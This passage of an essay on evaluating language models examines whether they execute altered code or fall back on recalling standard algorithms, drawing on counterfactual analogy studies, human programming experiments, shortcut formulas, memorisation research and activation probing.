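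| Result for each list | Mostly the same lists are hard | Different lists are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 31 | 26 |
| Only the standard version right | 9 | 14 |
| Only the altered version right | 1 | 6 |
| Both versions wrong | 9 | 4 |

If we ignore the pairing, the scores are 80% and 64% in both columns. The difference is 16 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so it could be due to chance.

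With the pairing, we can set aside the lists on which both versions had the same result, because they don't show which version is harder. The remaining lists are the discordant pairs. If the alteration made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. In the first column they split 9 to 1, and a split at least that uneven happens only about 2% of the time. In the second column they split 14 to 6, which happens about 12% of the time. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.)

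Pairing the two versions by input is most useful when the same inputs are hard for both, as long lists usually are for sorting. It controls for differences between inputs but not between programs, so a model will still fail the altered version more often if that version is harder.

More runs also can't make up for testing few algorithms. If alterations made no difference and a model were equally likely to do better on either version in each of five pairs, it would do better on the same version in all five one time in 16. This calculation ignores the size of the drops in the first study, which is further evidence that the alterations mattered, but five algorithms are too few to support a claim about standard algorithms in general. The 112 functions that Yang and colleagues altered are a better basis for such a claim.

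### The dispute over rearranged alphabets

Researchers who study analogy have argued over similar questions. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy puzzle. Some of these puzzles show a change to a string of letters, such as a b c d becoming a b c e, and ask for the same change to i j k l. Most people answer i j k m.

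GPT-3 might have learned such patterns from text that uses the ordinary alphabet, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tried the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. GPT-3 did much worse than people. Wu and colleagues applied the same reasoning in ThonPy and their other changed tasks, which they call "counterfactual tasks".

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made the test more systematic in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet and wrote 420 puzzles for each of these conditions and 420 for the ordinary alphabet. In one altered alphabet, b and u trade places, so the letter after t is b. If "a u c d" becomes "a u c e", then "q r s t" should become "q r s b". A model that uses the ordinary alphabet would answer "q r s u", which corresponds to giving the standard algorithm's output for altered code.

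Across all the alphabets, including some made of symbols, people got 75% of the puzzles right and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about equally well no matter how many letters had moved, but the models did worse on the rearranged alphabets.

Lewis and Mitchell also sorted a sample of the wrong answers by hand. Some of GPT-4's errors came from using the ordinary alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell grouped these with other misapplied rules, and the whole group made up only 33% of the errors, so falling back on the ordinary alphabet probably explains a minority of the failures. This estimate is rough because the sample included puzzles with the ordinary alphabet and with symbols, where that mistake isn't possible.

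### Was counting the problem?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the puzzles with rearranged alphabets also test counting. They argue that a model has to convert each letter to its position in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting along a list. GPT-4 could not reliably give the distance between two letters. When the letters were at most two places apart, it was right 10.8% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the possible distances at random.

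They then gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code. Without being told to, it used the tool to look up positions, and it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. Without the tool, GPT-4 got 21.7% right.

In Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the model with the tool could reason at length, while the model without it had to give only its answer, so the reasoning might have made the difference. The published version added two controls. GPT-4 got 22.5% right when it had the tool but was told not to use it. When it had no tool but could write out its reasoning, it improved somewhat but still did worse than people and worse than it did with code. The code itself therefore seems to have helped.

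Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, objected that one can solve such a puzzle by knowing which letter comes next, without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They had tested GPT-4 on this separately. For letters that had moved, it named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because naming the next letter is easier than measuring a distance, and Webb and colleagues had shuffled the alphabet more thoroughly. Half of their puzzles also used steps of two places, so being able to name the next letter was not enough to solve them.

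Some of GPT-4's errors could reflect either poor counting or recall. Ten of the two-step puzzles required it to extend a sequence, and it got nine wrong even though it could run code. It assumed that the step was one place instead of using code to measure it. Webb and colleagues attribute this to poor counting, but one place is also the usual step in such puzzles, so a model relying on familiar patterns would make the same mistake.

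Lewis and Mitchell's later study tests a change that involves no letter counting. The solver fills in the missing entry of a three-by-three grid of numbers, normally the one at the bottom right. When the researchers moved the gap, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions, so it had understood the layout. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference.

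Difficulty with counting can't explain the result for the moved gap, but answering without reasoning might, because the prompt told the models to give only the answer. Lewis and Mitchell left tests with written reasoning for later work. Webb and colleagues have the stronger argument on one point about the letter puzzles. GPT-4 could find the rule once it had the letters' positions, so its low score without them was poor evidence that it couldn't reason by analogy.

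### What carries over to altered algorithms

Researchers can adapt the check on single letters to code. For descending bubble sort, they can show a model two numbers and the changed comparison, and ask whether the program swaps them. If the model fails this, its score on the full algorithm is not evidence of recall.

Passing the check is less informative, because errors accumulate over a full run. A model that gets 98% of single comparisons right would process a list of ten without an error only about 40% of the time, so the check needs enough questions to distinguish 98% accuracy from 99.9%.

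The code tool from the letter puzzles wouldn't suit output prediction, because an interpreter would do the whole task. In the puzzles, code supplied the positions, but GPT-4 still had to find the rule and apply it. A closer equivalent would be to supply only the result of the step suspected of causing the failure. For the alternating sum, the prompt could list which values of i are even and leave the additions and subtractions to the model.

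The objection that the altered version requires extra skills is stronger for some pairs than for others. Counting is an extra skill that the ordinary alphabet hardly requires, because a model has seen the alphabet so often. A descending sort requires the same skills as an ascending sort, except that the version La Malfa and colleagues printed also requires subtraction. The alternating sum is more open to the objection.

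Altered algorithms also have an advantage over letter puzzles, which can have more than one defensible answer. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l could become i j k m, or it could become i j k e if the rule is to replace the last letter with e. A program returns one output for a given input, so any other answer is wrong, unless the prompt leaves it unclear whether to report what the code does or what its author meant.

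### How programmers read unconventional code

People rely on familiar patterns in code too. *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (Soloway and Ehrlich, 1984) describes two kinds of knowledge that expert programmers use. "Plans" are stock pieces of code, such as a running total, and "rules of programming discourse" are the conventions for combining them. Experts who depend on this knowledge should lose some of their advantage when a program breaks the conventions.

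Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, tested this with two programs that average a series of numbers. The number 99999 marks the end of the series and should not count towards the average. In simplified form, the programs look like this:

```
sum = 0                        sum = -99999
____________                   ____________
repeat:                        repeat:
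    read num                       read num
    if num is not 99999:           sum = sum + num
        sum = sum + num            count = count + 1
        count = count + 1      until num is 99999
until num is 99999
```

The program on the left skips the final 99999. The one on the right adds it, but starts the sum at −99999 to cancel it out. Participants had to fill in the blank line without knowing what the program was for. The correct line is `count = 0` on the left and `count = -1` on the right, because the loop on the right also counts the final 99999.

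Of the 47 people who saw the conventional program, 37 (79%) got the line right, compared with 3 of the 44 (7%) who saw the unconventional one. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the printed counts and the statistical test agree with each other.) The unconventional program is shorter and has less nesting, so it would score as easier on standard measures of complexity.

"Advanced" meant only that participants had finished at least two semesters of programming, so we can't infer from these figures how professionals would do. Soloway and colleagues also don't report what the wrong answers were. If most were `count = 0`, people were making the same kind of mistake as a model that gives the standard answer.

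Familiarity can also slow people down instead of causing errors. *Tacit Programming Knowledge* (Soloway and Ehrlich, 1982) used a program that prints ten square roots, with the line that sets the number N left blank. A later line makes N positive if it is negative, which suggests that N comes from the user. In a second version, an extra line sets N to 0 at the start, which suggests that the program calculates N itself.

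Novices took about the same time on both versions. More advanced programmers were faster than novices on the first version but slower on the second, apparently because they noticed the conflict. They still chose to read N from the user about equally often in both versions. A comparable test of reasoning models would record how much they write as well as whether they are correct, since a model might get every altered algorithm right but need much more reasoning.

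Neither experiment provides a human baseline for the five pairs. Filling in a blank line invites a guess about the author's intention, and participants in the 1983 experiment had to choose the line that "most reasonably completes the program". In output prediction, the code is complete and the author's intention doesn't affect the answer. A fair comparison would give programmers and models the same altered algorithms, with enough time for the programmers to trace them on paper.

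### Does a shared mistake show a lack of reasoning?

La Malfa and colleagues write that their experiments as a whole provide evidence that language models are "not even 'Chinese rooms'". In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle argued that following rules is not the same as understanding. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that language models don't even follow the rules reliably.

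Failures on altered algorithms are weak evidence that a model can't follow code. By the same argument, the 41 students who filled in the wrong line couldn't follow a program, yet most of them could presumably have traced that short loop if asked. Their mistake suggests that they went by what such programs usually look like, but it doesn't show that they had no other way to answer. Similarly, when a model gives the answer for the standard algorithm, that is evidence only of how it answered that one question. Finding out whether it could have followed the code requires changing the prompt or letting it reason for longer.

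But a mistake that people share doesn't show that a model reasons as people do, either. In Lewis and Mitchell's first study, 39% of people's errors on the letter puzzles followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's, and very few people fell back on the ordinary alphabet. This difference may depend on the test conditions. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 use code, 38% of its remaining errors followed a valid alternative rule, almost the same as for people.

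## Does passing the altered version show that the model executed it?

If a model returns [3, 2, 1] for descending bubble sort, its output almost certainly reflects the changed comparison. But the model may have taken a shortcut instead of making each comparison.

Four of the five altered versions in the first study have an easy way around the code:

| Altered version | How to get the right answer without running it |
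|---|---|
| Descending sort | Write the list from largest to smallest |
| Padovan numbers | Recall the sequence |
| Alternating sum | Use −n/2 for even n and (n − 1)/2 for odd n |
| n + 1 prime | Add 1 and recall whether the result is prime |
| Altered Collatz sum | No known formula, though a short sequence may be familiar |

(The formulas in this table and below come from working through the code by hand.)

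A perfect score on these pairs would therefore show that a model can tell the altered versions from the standard ones, but not that it executed them.

### Altered versions that are already familiar

Padovan numbers are less famous than Fibonacci numbers, but a model that recognises the rule can still recall that the answer for n = 10 is 12. Different starting values make recall much harder. If a, b and c start at 2, 5 and 1 instead of 1, 1 and 1, the routine runs the same number of steps but returns 35, and that sequence is unlikely to be in the model's training data.

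Newer models may also have trained on both the code and the answers, because La Malfa and colleagues printed their pairs in 2024 and put their prompts and logs in a public repository. Such exposure has already spoiled at least one well-known benchmark. Meeus and colleagues note that OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions almost word for word.

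Rewording a published pair may not be enough to rule out recall. Meeus and colleagues found functional memorisation, in which a model reproduces what a function does using different code. One function in their study contained fixed values for particular cities. Given only its opening, the open model OLMo-3-32B wrote a differently structured function that matched the original on 80% of the test inputs. An earlier saved copy of the model, without the same training on that code, wrote a version that matched on none.

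A smaller model trained on the same data memorised fewer of the selected functions in this way, 0.7% to 2.8% compared with 1.0% to 3.4% for OLMo-3-32B. Repetition in the training data also seems to make this kind of memorisation more likely. The Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in behaviour but not in wording averaged 83 near-duplicates in meaning in the training data, compared with 14 for other functions. Public code contains many versions of bubble sort, both ascending and descending, so this kind of memory is probably strong for the routines used in these tests.

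The percentages themselves don't apply to altered algorithms, because Meeus and colleagues chose functions with distinctive logic, such as business rules. The later copies of the models had also received more training overall, so some of the matches may reflect better programming skill.

### Formulas that replace the loop

The pairing shortcut for the alternating sum gives a general formula. When n is even, there are n/2 pairs worth −1 each, so the total is −n/2. When n is odd, the last even number, n − 1, has no partner, so the total is (n − 1)/2.

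For n = 1,000, the formula gives −500 immediately, while the loop takes 2,000 small operations. A model that got each operation right 99.9% of the time would reach the correct total in about 14% of attempts. If a model regularly answers −500 in a line or two, it is almost certainly using the formula.

It is hard to write a short loop whose result has no formula. The simpler alternating sum, with `tot = i - tot` as its main line, just returns n/2 rounded down. Changing `c = a + b` to `c = a + i` in the Fibonacci routine gives (n/2)² for even n, so it returns 25 for n = 10. Even the unfamiliar control program suggested for the alternating sum, which either subtracts i or adds 3, returns 7 + 3n/2 − n²/4 for even n. A model might not find these formulas, but a test of execution shouldn't rely on that.

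### Reasoning about code without running it

A model that derives a formula from the code has reasoned about the code without executing it. The nested-loop results of La Malfa and colleagues probably include examples. GPT-4 outperformed Llama-3-70B on nested loops, even though Llama-3-70B had done better on several kinds of code without them. GPT-4's responses were shorter only beyond two levels of nesting, and both models' scores fell as the nesting got deeper.

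La Malfa and colleagues call GPT-4's method "pattern matching", which could mean a careful derivation or a lucky guess. A small program shows the difference:

```python
a = -2
for x in range(5):
    for y in range(5):
        for z in range(5):
            a += 2
```

The last line runs 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times, so `a` ends at −2 + 250 = 248. To calculate this, a model has to read the starting value, the amount added, the number of loops and their limits. If any of these changes, so does its answer. A model that guesses from the usual results of similar programs would also give a short answer, so response length alone doesn't show whether the model calculated or guessed.

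Small edits can help show whether a model executed the code. Suppose we add `a -= 1` to the second loop, after the innermost loop has finished. The new line runs 25 times, and the correct answer becomes 223. A model that derived the first answer should be able to adjust it, but one that guessed probably won't be able to.

Reasoning about code and executing it therefore need different tests. A researcher can test reasoning by making many small edits to the code and checking that the model's answers change correctly, whatever method it uses. Testing execution requires programs on which shortcuts don't help.

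Whether a model needs to execute the code or can use a shortcut depends on what the model is used for. A shortcut is fine for predicting the effect of an edit. But if the test is meant to measure how well the model follows long procedures, a high score from shortcuts is misleading, because many such procedures have no formula.

Giving a model a shortcut doesn't necessarily help it, either. In a pilot, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 12 difficult programs with long runs, three times each. It got 24 of the 36 outputs right without help and 26 when the prompt included a useful rule about the program, such as a relation between successive values. When the model also had to explain its answer, it got 24 right both with and without the rule. The pilot had too few programs to rule out a modest benefit, and the model may have found some of the rules on its own.

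### Programs with no formula to find

A table of random numbers is a simple way to keep a formula out of a loop:

```python
table = [4, 7, 1, 9, 0, 6, 2, 8, 5, 3]

def r(n):
    t = 3
    for i in range(n):
        t = table[(t + i) % 10]
    return t
```

Each pass adds i to t, keeps the last digit and looks it up in the table. For n = 10, the program returns 4. The arithmetic is easy, but each new value depends on an arbitrary table, so no simple formula gives the result. A researcher can also shuffle the table for every question, so that a model cannot have memorised the answer.

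Each digit appears exactly once in the table, so different values of t always lead to different values on the next pass. A single slip therefore always makes the final answer wrong, whereas bubble sort can still end in the right answer after some slips. A random guess would be right 10% of the time, or 1% with a table of 100 numbers.

This design doesn't rule out every shortcut. A network could combine several passes into one larger rearrangement of the digits, much as some of the models trained by Li, Guo and Andreas combined swaps in groups. The design also can't replace tests that use altered algorithms. Its program doesn't resemble any well-known algorithm, so a model could trace it perfectly and still rely on recall when given bubble sort.

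### Asking for values partway through

Another option is to keep the sorting routine but ask for the list before it is fully sorted. On [2, 4, 1, 3], descending bubble sort gives [4, 2, 3, 1] after its first pass. A descending insertion sort, which puts one number at a time in its place, gives [4, 2, 1, 3] after its first step. Both end with [4, 3, 2, 1], so a model that only writes the numbers in descending order gets the final answer right but can't produce the intermediate lists that way.

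Several benchmarks already test models on values inside loops. *CodeSense* (2025), for example, includes questions about how many times a loop runs and what a variable holds after a certain pass and after the loop ends.

These questions can have shortcuts too. Chen and colleagues give the example of a contest program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and counts the stretches for which a repeated logical operation gives 1. The long input is "01" repeated 501 times. The model has to predict the count after 501 of the 1,002 passes (63,250) and the final count (251,502).

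But the input is so regular that both numbers have simple formulas. After k repetitions of "01", the count is k(k + 1), so 501 repetitions give 501 × 502 = 251,502. The halfway point comes after 250 repetitions and one extra 0, which adds 2 × 250, so the count there is 250 × 251 + 500 = 63,250. A model that traced the first eight characters could notice the pattern and answer both questions. A random string of the same length would make such a shortcut much harder to find.

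A complete written trace is better evidence, but a model can still copy a value into the trace instead of computing it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes how this can happen with recursive programs, in which a function calls itself. If the result of a call appears elsewhere in the text, a model may learn to copy it. The copied value is right on the training examples but can be wrong when the surrounding text changes.

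### Longer runs

Longer runs should make execution less reliable but have little effect on a model's accuracy if it uses a formula instead. Chen and colleagues gave each program a shorter and a longer input. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort predicted 93.0% of the outputs correctly on the shorter inputs and 77.0% on the longer ones. Across the four model settings with high reasoning effort, switching to the longer input turned 339 right answers on Python programs into wrong ones and only 26 wrong answers into right ones.

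This suggests that the models did not always rely on formulas. However, longer inputs can also mean larger numbers, longer outputs and different branches, so length itself may not have caused the errors.

A comparison across programs suggests the opposite. If a model makes errors at a constant rate per step, doubling the number of steps should at least double the odds of a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues compared runs of different lengths on the Python programs, adjusting for the model, the question type and the amount of data the program held at once. Each doubling raised the odds of an error by only about 5%, with an uncertainty range from a 1% fall to an 11% rise.

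Models would produce such a weak relationship if they often used shortcuts, but it would also appear if the programs with the longest runs in the collection had the simplest loops. Chen and colleagues stress that one can't tell from their measurements whether a model simulated the program, derived a formula or recognised the algorithm.

A cleaner test would change only the number of passes in one program whose output can't be calculated with a formula, such as the random table above. If accuracy falls steadily as the number of passes grows, that would suggest the model is executing the program but making occasional mistakes. If accuracy stays high, the length of the model's written reasoning can help show whether it traced every pass.

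### An unfamiliar set of instructions

Familiar code is also easier to avoid in a little-used language. *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) took 92 tasks from five programming games, each with its own small instruction set. In one game, the only instruction subtracts one stored number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less.

On this machine, even addition is done by subtraction. Suppose x is 3, y is 4 and z is 0. Subtracting x from z makes z equal to −3, and subtracting z from y then makes y equal to 7, the sum of x and the original y.

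Pola and colleagues tested 14 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models received the rules and a task, and had up to five attempts to write a working program, receiving error messages between attempts. The best model, Google's Gemma-4 31B, solved 23 tasks on its first attempt and 56 in total. No model solved any of the ten tasks in a game about drawing pictures.

Many programs failed before they could run. In the game with a single instruction, 89% of first attempts did not follow the language's grammar. Pola and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 grade each model's plan and program separately, from 0 to 3. In the same game, the plans averaged 1.71 and the programs 0.77, which suggests that models often planned better than they coded. These grades depend on GPT-5.5's judgement, though, and every solved task automatically got full marks for both plan and program.

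The benchmark tests whether models can write programs, so its scores are weak evidence of whether they can execute them. But the same games would work well for output prediction. A prompt could contain the rules, a finished program and an input, and the model would have to predict the final stored numbers. It wouldn't have to write valid code, so grammar mistakes wouldn't hide its ability to follow the rules.

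Unfamiliar instructions make a program harder to read as well as harder to recognise, so a low score would be ambiguous. A high score would be fairly good evidence that the model had used the rules in the prompt, but not conclusive, because the games are published and Pola and colleagues can't rule out that some solutions were in the training data.

### Following a system without knowing what mattered

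Correct execution doesn't guarantee that a model can explain the result. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Mealy machines, simple systems in which the current state and the input determine the output and the next state at each step.

One of their examples is a bot that handles proposed changes to a program. On the first day, the change passes its tests and a reviewer approves it, so the bot sends it on for review. On the second day, the tests fail and nobody approves the change, so the bot puts it on hold.

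In the simulation task, the model must give the output and next state for each step. In the second task, it must identify which inputs, if removed, would have changed an output. Both inputs were necessary on the first day, but neither mattered on the second day because the bot had only one possible move from its current state.

DeepSeek-R1 got 96.0% of the simulation steps right, but on steps where at least one input was necessary, it identified exactly the necessary ones only 32.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.6% on simulation and 32.8% on identifying necessary inputs. Among models without extended reasoning, more than 94% of wrong answers on the second task included unnecessary inputs.

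Holzer and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like causal reasoning is only simulation. For output prediction, their simulation scores are encouraging because they suggest that the models can follow rules given in the prompt. But the low scores on the second task show that a model can follow a system correctly without being able to identify what the system's output depended on. A model might likewise trace a descending sort and still be unable to say which inputs would need to change for the result to differ.

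The researchers also hid part of each machine's rules. With three quarters of the rules missing, DeepSeek-V3.2's simulation score without extended reasoning fell from 79.5% to 31.8%, while its score for identifying necessary inputs fell only from 24.4% to 21.0%. We would expect a large drop in simulation from a model that reads the rules, since it can't look up a missing rule.

The same check would work for altered algorithms. A researcher could blank out the changed comparison in descending bubble sort and ask for the output again. The code would no longer determine the sort direction, so a model that reads it should point this out or become much less accurate. If the model still gives the descending list every time without mentioning the missing comparison, its answer must come from something other than the code.

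### Reading program states from inside a model

In all these tests, researchers infer a model's method from what it writes. They can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. If a model is executing a program, its activations should contain information about the program's state.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked for this information in a small transformer with 350 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each program had 6 to 10 instructions and no loops or branches. Before each program, the training text included five starting grids and the resulting grids, but none of the grids in between.

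After training, the model wrote programs that produced the right final grids for 92.4% of new examples. Jin and Rinard recorded its activations after each instruction it wrote, and trained small classifiers, called probes, on these activations to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it was facing an obstacle. The best probe averaged about 82% accuracy across the three. In the second half of the model's training, the probes became more accurate as the model got better at writing correct programs.

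A probe's success doesn't prove that the model represents the robot's state. The activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the state from those.

To check this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant, for example by making "turn right" turn the robot left. They recalculated the robot's states under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict them from the same activations. This is like an operator swap, except that the probe has to learn the new meanings and the model never sees them. If the activations only recorded the instructions, the new probes should do about as well as the old ones.

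| Type of probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five instructions reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, so the activations seem to contain some information about the real states. The size of the drop is better evidence for this than the 82%. The most powerful probe still reached 76.1% when every instruction had a new meaning, which suggests that the probe itself could compute much of the answer.

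The model may not use a state that is present in its activations, because the state can be a by-product of other calculations and have no effect on the output. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations to represent a different state and see whether the output changes to match. Jin and Rinard did not do this, but they cite a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues did, using a model trained on records of the board game Othello. When the researchers edited the model's internal representation of the board, its next moves fitted the edited board.

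A similar experiment could show what happens inside a model that passes an altered algorithm. Researchers could train probes on unfamiliar programs that rearrange lists, then apply the probes while the model predicts the output of a descending bubble sort. A model that executes the code should represent the partly sorted lists, such as [4, 2, 3, 1], while one that takes a shortcut might represent only the input and the final order. If the probes find the partly sorted lists, researchers could swap two numbers in the model's representation of one, and the model's answer should then match what the remaining comparisons would produce from the changed list. Researchers would need access to the model's activations, which only the developers have for most leading commercial systems.
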